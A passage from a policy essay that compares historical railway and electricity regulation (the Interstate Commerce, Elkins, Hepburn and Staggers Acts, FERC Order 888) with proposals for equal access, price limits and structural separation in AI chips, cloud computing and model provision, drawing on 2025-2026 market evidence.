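Approval would change less about AI than the word "commodity" suggests. The Commodity Exchange Act defines a commodity so broadly that nearly any good or service qualifies once people trade futures on it. The exceptions are onions and cinema box-office receipts, which Congress removed after complaints from those industries. Compute would meet this definition because exchanges trade contracts on it, without any finding that it resembles traditional commodities such as wheat.

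The purposes of the Commodity Exchange Act are to prevent price manipulation, protect traders from fraud and make sure people pay what they owe on contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission can pursue a cloud provider for rigging an index, but it can't cap the provider's rental prices or make it serve a start-up. Those limits matter because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a better financial market for compute as a way to give start-ups and academics access to it. Futures could make a university's costs more predictable, but they wouldn't make chip time affordable for a university that can't already pay for it.

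AI safety is even further from the CFTC's job. The agency asked about money laundering and customer identity checks, but those checks apply to people who trade the contracts. In a cash-settled market, the traders and the chip renters may be entirely different people. A company could hedge the cost of training a dangerous model as easily as that of a harmless one, and the contract would pay the same amount.

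## Equal access and regulated prices, from railways to cloud and model providers

American railway law required railways to serve all customers and to charge them the same price for the same service. Commodity law can't give a start-up that rents compute these protections. Congress wrote the core of the railway law between 1887 and 1906, after farmers and small merchants had complained for decades that the railways favoured other customers.

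### Rebates and short hauls

A rebate was a partial refund that a railway paid to a favoured customer, usually in secret. If the published rate for a barrel of oil was $1 and the railway returned 25 cents to a large refiner that was its biggest customer, a small refiner would pay a third more to move the same barrel, however efficient his refinery was. The large refiner could then undercut him, take his customers and demand a larger rebate for the extra traffic.

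Standard Oil's railway rebates were notorious. In *Strengthening the Foundations*, a chapter of her history of the company, the journalist Ida Tarbell wrote that its contracts with three railways gave it rebates on the lowest rate anyone else paid. If a rival bargained for a discount, Standard's rate would fall too.

Railways paid rebates because track costs about the same whether ten or fifty trains a day use it. Any shipment that covered its own fuel and wages was worth carrying, so competing railways kept cutting prices until they struggled to pay for the track. An estimated 10% of all railway revenue was going back to customers as rebates before Congress acted against rebates in 1903, according to dwkcommentaries' blog history *Federal Regulation of Railroads During U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt’s First Term (1901-1905)* (2014).

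Prices also depended on whether a customer had a choice. Several railways might run between Chicago and New York while only one stopped at a particular town in Ohio. A railway could charge $20 to take a carload from Chicago to New York and $30 from the Ohio town, although that trip was about half as long. The railways argued that they would have lost the Chicago traffic at a higher price, and that the $20 helped pay for track that local customers would otherwise have had to support alone. But the higher rate still put an Ohio farmer at a disadvantage when competing in New York with farmers near Chicago.

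Illinois banned this practice, but in 1886 the Supreme Court struck down the law because only Congress can regulate trade between states.

### The railway Acts of 1887, 1903 and 1906

Congress responded the next year. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* reproduces the law, which had five main rules for railways:

- All charges had to be "reasonable and just".
- A railway couldn't charge one customer more than another for a similar service under similar conditions.
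- It couldn't charge more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, unless regulators allowed an exception.
- It had to print its rates, display them at every station and give ten days' notice of an increase.
- It couldn't share out traffic or earnings with its competitors.

Each railway filed its printed price list, called a tariff, with a new agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, and could lawfully charge only the filed prices. Customers could check their bills against the list at the station. Rebates were illegal because they hurt the competitors of the customers who received them.

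The Commission had to ask a court to enforce its orders, and the courts gave it little help. In 1894 it ordered railways to lower their rates from Chicago and Cincinnati to Atlanta and other southern cities. The railways ignored the order, and in 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with them. Justice David Brewer wrote that judging whether a past rate was reasonable was a judicial task, but setting future rates was a legislative one that Congress hadn't clearly given the Commission. A railway that lost a case could therefore replace an unreasonable rate with one that was slightly lower.

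The Elkins Act of 1903 targeted rebates by making any departure from the filed rate an offence, for the customer as well as the railway, with fines of $1,000 to $20,000. The Hepburn Act of 1906 then gave the Commission the power it had lacked to set maximum rates. After a complaint and a hearing, it could set one for up to two years, and a railway that knowingly disobeyed owed $5,000 for each day. Railways now had to give 30 days' notice of any price change, including a cut. The Commission could also dictate how they kept their accounts and send people to inspect them, which it needed to do to judge their costs.

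### How regulators worked out a rate

The Hepburn Act didn't define a reasonable rate. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*, that left the courts to apply their own rule from an 1898 case, *Smyth v. Ames*, which entitled a railway to a fair return on the value of its property. Regulators of railways, power companies and telephones came to use a formula:

revenue = operating cost + capital base × allowed return

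Operating cost includes wages, fuel and depreciation, which is the share of the equipment's cost that the company writes off each year. The capital base is the value of the property that serves customers. For example, a railway with $14 million a year in operating costs and an allowed return of 6% on $100 million of property may collect $14 million + $6 million = $20 million a year. If it carries 2 billion ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile), its average rate is one cent per ton-mile.

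The Commission didn't make every customer pay the average. It let railways charge more for valuable goods, whose owners could afford it, and kept the rates on coal and grain low:

| Freight | Ton-miles | Rate per ton-mile | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and grain | 1.5 billion | 0.7 cents | $10.5 million |
| Manufactured goods | 0.5 billion | 1.9 cents | $9.5 million |
| Total | 2 billion | 1 cent | $20 million |

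The formula has two weaknesses. The value of a railway depends on what it can earn, which depends on the rates, so courts that based rates on value were reasoning in a circle. The Supreme Court stopped requiring rates to be based on value in 1944. The second weakness is that because the company earns its return on capital, it has a reason to buy more equipment than it needs, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962.

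### Trucks and the Staggers Act

The rate structure in the table works only while the makers of manufactured goods have no better way to ship them. If trucks took half of that freight, the railway would lose $4.75 million of revenue, but its operating costs would fall by perhaps only $1.75 million because it would still have to maintain its track. Its return would drop from 6% to 3%. To restore the 6% return, the Commission would have to raise the rate on coal and grain from 0.7 to 0.9 cents, and coal and grain shippers would fight the increase.

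Something like this happened to the whole industry, according to the National Academies' *Study Background, Charge, and Approach*, part of a 2015 review for Congress. Railways wanted to cut their prices on valuable freight to keep it off the roads, but the Commission often stopped them because a discount by one railway would hurt the others. The Commission also made unprofitable lines hard to close, and in the 1970s it did not let rates rise as fast as costs. The railways' share of freight fell from 56.1% to 37.5% in the thirty years before 1980, according to *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, a federal summary, and nine companies were bankrupt. The government merged several failed north-eastern railways into Conrail and spent more than $7 billion on it between 1976 and 1981.

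The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railways and their customers sign confidential contracts at any price they liked, which the old law was meant to prevent. Regulators soon exempted most of the freight that trucks could carry. For the rest, customers could challenge a rate only if they had no effective alternative and the rate was above 180% of the shipment's variable cost. For example, if a shipment added $1,000 to the railway's costs, nobody could challenge a rate below $1,800.

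The National Academies' figures for the largest railways show what followed:

| | 1979 | 1995 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight (billions of ton-miles) | 905 | 1,306 | 1,741 |
| Revenue per ton-mile (2013 cents) | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Employees | 475,000 | 188,000 | 163,000 |
| Ton-miles per employee (millions) | 2.0 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Railroad productivity grew by 3.7% a year between 1980 and 2008, about three and a half times as fast as in American private business generally, according to the Cato Institute's *Railroad Performance Under Staggers Act*. The industry's trade group says average inflation-adjusted rates were 46% lower in 2025 than in 1981 (Association of American Railroads, *What Is the Staggers Rail Act of 1980?*).

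The Act probably deserves only part of the credit for these changes. Revenue per ton-mile falls when railways carry more coal over longer distances, as they increasingly did after 1980, even if no individual rate changes. Studies that adjusted for such shifts mostly found smaller rate cuts, of 10% to 25% by about 1990, and one found none. Railways also shifted some costs onto their customers, according to a study by the regulator reported in Heavy Duty Trucking. Martland, in *Productivity Improvements in the U.S. Rail Freight Industry, 1980-2010*, found that railways halved their real costs per ton-mile but thought it wrong to call deregulation the primary reason. Still, traffic and profits soon recovered after a long decline, which is hard to explain if the old rules did no damage.

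Customers also stopped receiving most of the productivity gains. The Cato Institute estimates that railways passed on all of the gains through lower rates until 2000, and kept about 90% of them after that. The four largest railways' share of the market rose from 35% in 1980 to about 90% by 2000, after a series of mergers.

### Whom the railway rules protected

On one reading, Congress was protecting farmers and small businesses from companies they couldn't avoid. The abuses were real, the public demanded action for years, and coal and grain customers defended their low rates until the end.

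On the other, the railways used the government to run a cartel. Their owners accepted the 1887 law because they thought only it could stop ruinous competition, according to Sage American History's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act*. The Pennsylvania Railroad pressed for the Elkins Act (Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Elkins Act*), which saved the railways money by making it a crime to give discounts. By late 1904, critics were complaining that the Act had reduced rebates but made it easier for railways to fix prices. Later laws required a new railway to get permission before entering a market, and exempted the industry's joint price-setting from antitrust law.

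Each reading is right about some of the rules. A maximum rate helps customers, and so does a ban on charging the Ohio farmer more for a shorter trip. Minimum rates, entry permits and bans on discounts mostly help established sellers. The ban on rebates helped both groups, because it protected small refiners from Standard Oil and railways from its bargaining power.

### Equal access at each layer of AI

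Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the railway rules to AI. Chip designers and manufacturers would have to treat customers equally, at least until chips are less scarce. Cloud providers would have to accept all comers and publish uniform prices. Model developers would have to give businesses equal access through their APIs, so that app makers could adapt the models for their own products. Owners of commercial data collections would have a similar duty, which would help new developers train models. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest rules that make it easier to switch providers, which they compare to the law that lets people keep their phone number when they change carriers.

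They doubt that antitrust suits would work, partly because of a 2009 Supreme Court case. Internet providers that had to rent lines from AT&T and also compete with it for customers complained that it charged them so much for the lines, and its own customers so little, that they couldn't make money. The Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to rent them the lines, so it had no duty to rent them at a price that let the providers compete. A cloud company that also makes models could treat other model developers the same way.

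Equal access doesn't require a regulator to decide what a fair price is, but the owner can get round it by charging everyone a price that only its own subsidiary can afford. That is why legislators sometimes add price limits. Setting them would be harder for chips than for railways. Suppose a cloud company pays $300 million for 10,000 chips, spends $40 million a year on electricity, buildings and staff, may earn 10% and rents out its chips 70% of the time, which comes to about 61 million chip-hours a year. If the regulator assumes that the chips last five years, the company writes off $60 million a year. Its price in the first year is:

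($40 million + $60 million + $30 million) ÷ 61.3 million hours = $2.12 an hour

If the regulator assumes three years, the company writes off $100 million a year and the price is 31% higher, at $2.77. Locomotives last for decades, so a disagreement of a couple of years over their lifespan would hardly have changed a freight rate.

### Who keeps the gains

The case for price limits is strongest if AI providers would otherwise take most of the benefit their customers create. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar argues that they might. Investors in railways, power companies and telephone networks often lost their money, he says, but society kept the benefits. Iowa farmers who could reach Chicago by rail specialised in the best crops for their land, bought machinery and kept the extra income. Factory owners who rearranged their works around electric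 motors kept most of what they gained. The infrastructure owners couldn't take most of these gains because regulators eventually capped their rates, they couldn't see which customers were doing best, and a railway company didn't know how to run a farm.

Kshirsagar thinks AI providers face none of these limits. They charge by the token with no cap, so their income rises as a customer's app succeeds. They can see from API requests which apps are working and then build a competing one, and companies such as Microsoft and Google already sell office software to the same customers. He adds that AI chips last only one to three years, so a crash wouldn't leave newcomers with cheap equipment the way failed telephone companies left cables.

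The argument that chips wear out quickly looks weaker than it did. The H100 came out in 2022, and renting one still cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026. That is a high price for a supposedly worn-out chip, although a shortage of newer chips may be keeping it up.

The contrast in pricing is also less sharp than he makes it. A token price works much like a price per kilowatt-hour, because a customer who earns more from the same number of tokens keeps the difference. Railways charged more for valuable goods, with the Commission's approval, but the rate was uniform for each kind of freight, so a farmer who grew more wheat per acre didn't pay more per ton. After 1980 most freight had no price cap, yet customers got all the gains for twenty years because trucks and other railways competed for their business. The railways began keeping the gains after they had merged into a few large companies. So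 the main question for AI is whether customers have alternatives.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of what companies spend on access to models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The leader changed within two years, which rarely happened on a railway line, but the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%. In cloud computing, the three leaders' combined share has barely changed, and Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year.

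**Token prices.** Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. Providers probably don't capture much of the value of abilities that get cheaper that fast. They have more power over the price of their newest models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024, it charged several times as much as for the previous Haiku and explained that the model was more intelligent. Railways also set rates by the value of the service to the customer. In December 2025 OpenAI priced GPT-5.2 40% above GPT-5.1. A lower price per token can still mean a higher bill, since a model that costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens to reason through a problem costs twice as much to use.

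In a 2025 survey of 100 large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But companies often use different models for different jobs, so they may not be able to replace any one of them easily. Menlo found that only 11% had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. In February 2026, the Pentagon depended on Claude alone for its most sensitive work.

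According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the best downloadable (open-weight) models trailed the best closed model by 8% on a popular ranking in January 2024 and by 1.7% a year later. Menlo estimated that open-weight models' share of business use nevertheless fell from 19% to 11% in 2025. They can still hold down the price of closed models, as trucks did for freight that stayed on the railway, because customers can threaten to switch. The threat is weaker for work that only the newest closed models do well.

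DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. On those figures, adding a second developer with an equivalent model to serve the same customers would raise the industry's compute bill by 71%, a cost pattern typical of a natural monopoly. But much of that research was for future models, and several companies have been willing to pay for their own models.

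The case for access rules is most convincing when providers cut off customers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that computing capacity was short. In August Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. In January 2026 it stopped rival coding tools from running on customers' flat-price Claude subscriptions, so users of those tools had to pay by the token. Its own tool, Claude Code, could still run on the subscriptions. Anthropic said that the rival tools broke its terms and made faults hard to diagnose. Whatever the reason, the effect was close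 to what AT&T's competitors complained about.

A company can have fair reasons to turn some customers away, including that they are dangerous. But Windsurf wasn't accused of misusing Claude, and its customers had done nothing wrong. A rule requiring reasonable notice and equal terms would have helped in these disputes, but a cap on token prices wouldn't have, because none of them was about high prices.

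### Objections and replies

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that is sceptical of antitrust intervention, argued in comments to the Justice Department that officials' concerns were misplaced. It pointed out that OpenAI beat Google and Meta to a successful chatbot even though they had far more data and had worked on AI for years. The group quoted the economist Susan Athey, who thought two or three good open models might be enough to restrain the owners of closed ones. It also warned that keeping big technology companies out of AI would remove the strongest challengers to the leading company.

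This is good evidence that an incumbent's data doesn't guarantee that it will win. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer can succeed without an incumbent's money, since OpenAI depended on billions of dollars from Microsoft. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written after DeepSeek's success, Sitaraman accepts that the model layer is "more competitive" than chips or cloud computing but points out that even the newer developers are very rich. Access rules would still let Google compete in AI, provided it sold to its rivals on equal terms.

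Narechania and Sitaraman reply that open models still need somewhere to run, usually one of the big clouds, and that a cloud company can profit from other people's open software, as Amazon did in 2019 when it launched a database service based on the open-source MongoDB. This reply is only partly convincing. A customer can move an open model to another cloud much more easily than it can get a closed model from another developer, so open models do limit what model developers can charge, even if they don't constrain the clouds.

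Critics also say that AI changes too fast for rules like these. Narechania and Sitaraman, who consider the industry's structure stable, answer that delay gives companies time to gain enough political power to block regulation. They add that on the internet, rules that stopped network owners from favouring their own services helped a huge number of new ones to start. These are good arguments for equal access, which depends on who controls what, but not for price control, which depends on what is being sold. A ton-mile of rail freight was much the same in 1920 as in 1910, but a model developer whose price per token is capped can meet the cap by giving customers a smaller model or less reasoning, and a regulator would struggle to notice.

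Publishing prices also has drawbacks. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% overnight. Under the 1906 notice rule it would have had to wait 30 days, giving competitors time to respond, and might not have made the cut. Requiring uniform prices would also ban the private discounts that large customers negotiate. Some of those discounts resemble the railway rebates Standard Oil received, but others help a new provider win its first large customer.

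Regulatory capture is the objection with the most history behind it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, wants governments to regulate AI companies through treaties as "transnational utilities", and a ban on capture is among her conditions (Bryson, in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*). She also wants the companies to help shape the rules, as she thinks any mature industry should. The railways helped shape theirs, and it's unclear how a treaty could allow this while preventing capture.

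A narrower rule, modelled on the Staggers Act, would protect only customers who have no effective alternative. Few buyers of ordinary model access would qualify in 2026, but some cloud customers might, and so might an app maker whose product depends on one developer's newest model. These customers would find it hard to prove that a price was too high. A railway customer who challenged a rate had to work out what it would cost a hypothetical railway to carry only that customer's freight. An app maker would have to estimate the costs of a hypothetical AI laboratory, and the model would be out of date before the estimate was finished.

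## Separating networks from the businesses that use them, from electricity to cloud computing

A network owner that also competes with its customers can cut their profits while charging everyone the same published price. The railways in Pennsylvania's anthracite fields, which supplied hard coal to eastern cities, also owned most of the coal. Suppose coal cost $2 a ton to dig and $1 to carry, and sold for $5 in New York. At a freight rate of $2, an independent mine would make $1 a ton. If the railway raised the rate to $3 for everybody, the independent would make nothing. The railway's own mines would also make nothing on paper, but the railway would earn an extra $1 on the freight, so its total profit per ton of its own coal would stay at $2.

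A regulator can stop this only by proving that $3 is too high. Congress tried to remove the motive instead.

### The commodities clause

The Hepburn Act of 1906 contained the first federal rule separating a network from the businesses that used it. From May 1908 a railway could not carry goods between states if it had mined, made or owned them, or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. Congress exempted timber and goods the railway needed for itself, such as coal for its locomotives.

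The anthracite railways challenged the clause, and in 1909 the Supreme Court upheld it but interpreted it so narrowly that it had little effect. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.*, Justice Edward White wrote that a railway could carry coal it had mined as long as it had sold the coal in good faith before the journey began. He also held that owning shares in a coal company didn't give a railway an interest in that company's coal. The Senate had voted down an amendment that would have covered shareholdings, which gave this reading some support. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented on the shareholding question.

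Railways now had a way to stay in the coal business. The Lackawanna railway set up a sales company, offered the shares to its own shareholders and sold it the coal at the mine. In 1915 the Court ruled that this company was too dependent on the railway to count as a separate buyer. But in 1936 it allowed a railway belonging to US Steel to carry steel from US Steel's mills, reasoning that the parent company, not the railway, owned the mills. The clause failed mainly because the Court considered who held legal title to the goods, which lawyers could rearrange, rather than who gained from favouring them.

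### Electricity under one owner

Early electric companies owned everything from the power station to the customer's meter. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, argued from 1898 that states should grant utilities exclusive territories and regulate their prices in return. Wisconsin and New York created commissions to do this in 1907, and most other states soon followed. The commissions set prices using much the same cost-plus-return formula as the railway regulators.

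Holding companies, which owned shares in many local utilities, then found ways around the commissions. A parent could charge its utilities inflated fees for engineering and management, which the utilities added to the costs their customers had to cover. The parent was usually in another state, so a commission couldn't inspect its books. A parent also needed little money to control its utilities. If half of each company's capital was voting shares and a parent needed half of those, $1 of the parent's money controlled $4 of capital in the first layer of companies below it and $64 in the third. By 1932, the year Insull's group collapsed, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned industry.

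In 1935, Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which let the Securities and Exchange Commission break up utility holding company groups, generally leaving each with one connected system and closely related businesses. The Federal Power Act, passed the same year, gave the federal government authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, which the states could not regulate. Neither law made utilities separate their power stations from their wires, and Congress dropped a proposed clause that would have made them carry other companies' power.

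### Opening the wires

That omission mattered when towns tried to leave their utility. Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When a few of them, including Elbow Lake, Minnesota, decided to run their own local networks, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power bought from a federal agency. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled four to three that the company had broken antitrust law by using its control of the lines to keep its retail monopoly. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had considered a duty to carry and rejected it. He also thought the towns would only replace one local monopoly with another.

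An antitrust case helped one set of towns after years of litigation, but changes in the economics of generating power pushed Congress towards a general rule. By the 1980s a modest gas-fired plant could generate power about as cheaply as a giant station, so generation was no longer a natural monopoly in most regions, although the wires still were. A 1978 law had already made utilities buy power from some small independent plants, and a 1992 law let federal regulators order a utility to carry a rival's power, case by case.

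In April 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made this general with Order 888. It required unbundling, which means that a network owner must sell access to the network apart from the goods carried over it. Every utility under FERC's jurisdiction that owned interstate transmission lines had to:

- offer other sellers service on terms comparable to those it gave itself.
- buy transmission for its own new wholesale trades under the same published tariff.
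- state separate prices for power, transmission and the services that keep the grid stable.

A companion order, 889, required utilities to post their spare capacity online and to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who traded power. FERC expected savings of $3.8 to $5.4 billion a year. It decided against forcing utilities to sell their plants or lines because it considered that more intrusive than necessary. By the end of 1999 it had concluded that utilities still had the motive and the opportunity to favour themselves, and it urged them to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators.

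Regulators have therefore tried separation at three strengths, each with a rough counterpart in the cloud:

| Strength | In electricity | A cloud counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff and prices | Order 888 | The cloud's own model teams rent chips on the published terms |
| Independent operator | Regional grid operators | An outside body assigns scarce chip time |
| Separate owners | Utilities sell their power plants | The cloud company sells its model business |

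Under an independent operator, power became a commodity that generators sell by auction. Generators offer power for each hour, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough to meet demand, then pays them all the price of the last one accepted. The wires remained a monopoly with regulated rates. In most of Texas, a household can choose among dozens of power retailers, but the same local company delivers the power from all of them, and state regulators set the delivery charge.

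### What unbundling achieved

California opened its electricity market to competition in 1998. Its three big private utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants, bought power mainly through daily auctions and had little freedom to sign long-term contracts. The state froze the retail prices of the two largest. In 2000 a hot summer, a drought that cut hydroelectric output and a rise in gas prices left supply tight, which gave generators a reason to withhold some of their power. For example, a company that could generate 1,000 megawatts at a cost of $50 a megawatt-hour made no profit when the price was $50. If it shut down 200 megawatts and the price rose to $150, it made $80,000 an hour on the remaining 800.

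Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated how much market power had raised wholesale electricity spending in California. For each hour, they compared the actual price with the estimated cost of the most expensive plant that a competitive market would have needed. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power, 21% to higher production costs and 20% to the extra profit that cheaper plants would have earned even under competition. In December 2000 the average price reached about $377 a megawatt-hour, roughly ten times its level a year before. California had rolling blackouts on several days in early 2001, and Pacific Gas & Electric, which had to resell power at a loss, filed for bankruptcy that April. Prices fell after FERC imposed broader price limits in June.

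The crisis is a strong argument against California's version of separation but a weaker one against separation in general. Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia compared California with New England and the mid-Atlantic grid in the summer of 1999. In the two eastern markets, many generators had promised to supply retail customers at fixed prices, so they gained little from pushing up the wholesale price. In simulations without those promises, eastern prices were far higher than actual prices, and wasteful production raised costs by more than 45%. Long-term contracts thus provided much of the restraint on wholesale prices that common ownership used to provide.

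Researchers have found clearer gains in how companies ran their plants:

- Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram followed large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999. Private utilities' plants in states that restructured cut labour and other non-fuel costs by 3 to 5% relative to similar plants in states that didn't, and by 6 to 12% relative to public and cooperative plants.
- Lucas Davis and Wolfram found that nuclear reactors ran about 10% better after deregulation and consolidation, mostly because they had fewer and shorter shutdowns.
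- Steve Cicala used hourly data on demand and plant costs as regions switched to market dispatch between 1999 and 2012. He estimated that the markets saved about $3 billion a year by running cheaper plants more and trading more power between areas.

Cicala's $3 billion is below FERC's forecast, but the two figures count different things.

Customers' gains are much less certain. Paul Joskow, using state data from 1970 to 2003, found that retail competition was associated with prices about 5 to 10% lower for households and 5% lower for industry. John Kwoka objected that legislators in many of these states had ordered price cuts at the start, so the early discounts are weak evidence that competition lowered prices. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal compared utilities in restructured states with matched utilities elsewhere from 1994 to 2016 and found that generating costs fell but sellers'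 markups rose by more, so prices went up. That fits the California evidence. If there are too few suppliers, separation can make them more efficient without customers receiving the savings.

### Who owns what in AI

The largest cloud companies own businesses at nearly every layer of the AI stack:

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini, investment in Anthropic | Gemini app |
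| Amazon | Trainium | AWS | Nova, investment in Anthropic | Alexa |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | MAI, investment in OpenAI | Copilot |
| SpaceX | None on sale | Rents out capacity | Grok | Grok app |

An independent model developer that rents chips from Google depends on a competitor, as independent coal mines did when they shipped on railroads that owned mines. Companies that build coding tools on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models face the same risk, because both firms sell coding tools of their own.

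Structural separation is the first tool that Narechania and Sitaraman take from the law of networks and utilities. They worry about high prices, but also that an integrated company will favour its own products, copy those of its customers and buy up rivals. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, made the general case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), citing the commodities clause as one precedent. The strictest version for AI would stop a cloud company from owning models or applications. A milder version would make it run them as separate companies that rent chips on the same terms as everyone else.

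The main argument against separation is that integration saves money. Before restructuring, David Kaserman and John Mayo estimated that an average-sized electric utility that both generated and distributed power had costs about 12% lower than two separate companies would have. Google can likewise design its chips around the models it plans to train. Integration can also avoid a double markup. If a task uses $1 of chips and electricity, and the cloud provider and the model developer each charge twice what they pay, the customer pays $4. A single owner that doubled its cost once would charge $2, and might sell enough extra to earn more overall. The double-markup argument depends on both companies having market power, so it is weak where several developers sell similar models.

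Integration also helps fund research. Google used advertising revenue to fund years of work at its DeepMind laboratory, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's billions before it had much revenue. A ban on cloud companies owning models would not by itself stop them from lending money or prepaying for services, but they would probably invest less if they couldn't share in the profits. A company would also lose some of what it learns by using its own cloud. Nobody has measured these losses for AI as economists have for electricity, and the companies that would have to provide the data have a stake in the result.

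Experience with electricity suggests at least one rule for any separation of AI, which is that it should not restrict long-term contracts. A model developer that can reserve chips for three years at a fixed price is much less exposed to its cloud provider than one that buys by the hour, and a provider that has already sold its capacity gains little from a shortage.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

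On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how large digital platforms may treat the businesses that depend on them. They are the first cloud services to be named and have until June 2027 to comply, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026). Amazon said it would appeal.

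Neither AWS nor Azure met the size thresholds that normally trigger the label, but the Commission can also designate a service after an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), a June press release, explains its reasoning. The Commission preliminarily found that high switching costs locked customers in, that Amazon and Microsoft had outspent their competitors, and that their AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appeared to capture much of the increase.

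Under the designation, Amazon can still own AWS, Nova and a stake in Anthropic. But it will have to let other companies' software work with AWS, make it easier for customers to leave, and stop favouring its own products, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). The DMA also forbids a gatekeeper to use its business customers' private data to compete with them, a rule similar to FERC's separation of grid staff from power traders. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but it can order a breakup only after repeated violations.

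The DMA was designed with app stores and search engines in mind, so the Commission is also investigating whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud. The duty not to rank one's own products first matters little to a customer renting servers. A duty to supply scarce chips to rivals on equal terms would matter much more, but the DMA doesn't clearly impose one on cloud providers.

AWS argued that the rules would reduce investment and innovation in Europe. Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. That complaint has some merit if the worry is integration, since Google is at least as integrated as Microsoft. It is weaker under the Commission's test of whether a service is an entrenched gateway between businesses and their customers in Europe, because AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services there.

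Britain has relied more on persuasion. In 2023 Ofcom, the communications regulator, raised concerns about the egress fees that cloud companies charge customers for moving data out, and about technical obstacles to using several clouds (Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*). It referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether to give Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules for each company (*Cloud services market investigation*).

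The CMA's board decided against this in March 2026. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, it cited changes the two companies had made since the inquiry, including lower egress fees. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, replied that voluntary commitments from large technology companies are difficult to enforce.

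The CMA seems to have partly accepted Hansford's view. In October it reported that more could be done to improve choice for British customers, and proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. Its earlier inquiry had objected to licence terms that made products such as Windows Server more expensive to run on rival clouds, a squeeze much like the coal railways'. In November the CMA asked developers for evidence about identity and access management, which controls which people and programs may use what, and Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many machines (CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026)). Both can tie customers to a cloud long after egress fees have gone.

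American agencies have mostly studied the problem. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission's staff reported on the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds, and some investors gained access to sensitive technical and business information. The Justice Department went further in its case over Google's search monopoly. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped the request in March 2025.

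### Where the line would go

A company could easily use partnerships like these to get round a separation rule that covered only ownership. A law that made Amazon sell Nova but did not cover its investment in Anthropic would repeat the mistake of 1909. A stricter law would have to cover shareholdings, revenue-sharing and exclusive contracts, but still allow the ordinary long-term contracts that protect developers.

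The line between cloud and model businesses is the easier one to draw, because a cloud company rents out chips, storage and network capacity and can meter each of them. But chip time isn't uniform the way electricity is. A cloud company could give its own model team the newest chips a few months early, or house the team's servers in a better-connected building, while charging everyone the same hourly price. To catch this, inspectors would need to compare delivery dates, network speeds and breakdowns as well as bills.

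Some services are also hard to classify as either the network or a business that uses it. Amazon's Bedrock offers customers models from several developers, including Amazon's own Nova models, through a single API. If Amazon had to sell off Nova, it could presumably keep Bedrock and offer other companies' models there. It would still decide how to run them, and a host can save money by storing a model's weights less precisely, which can make the answers slightly worse.

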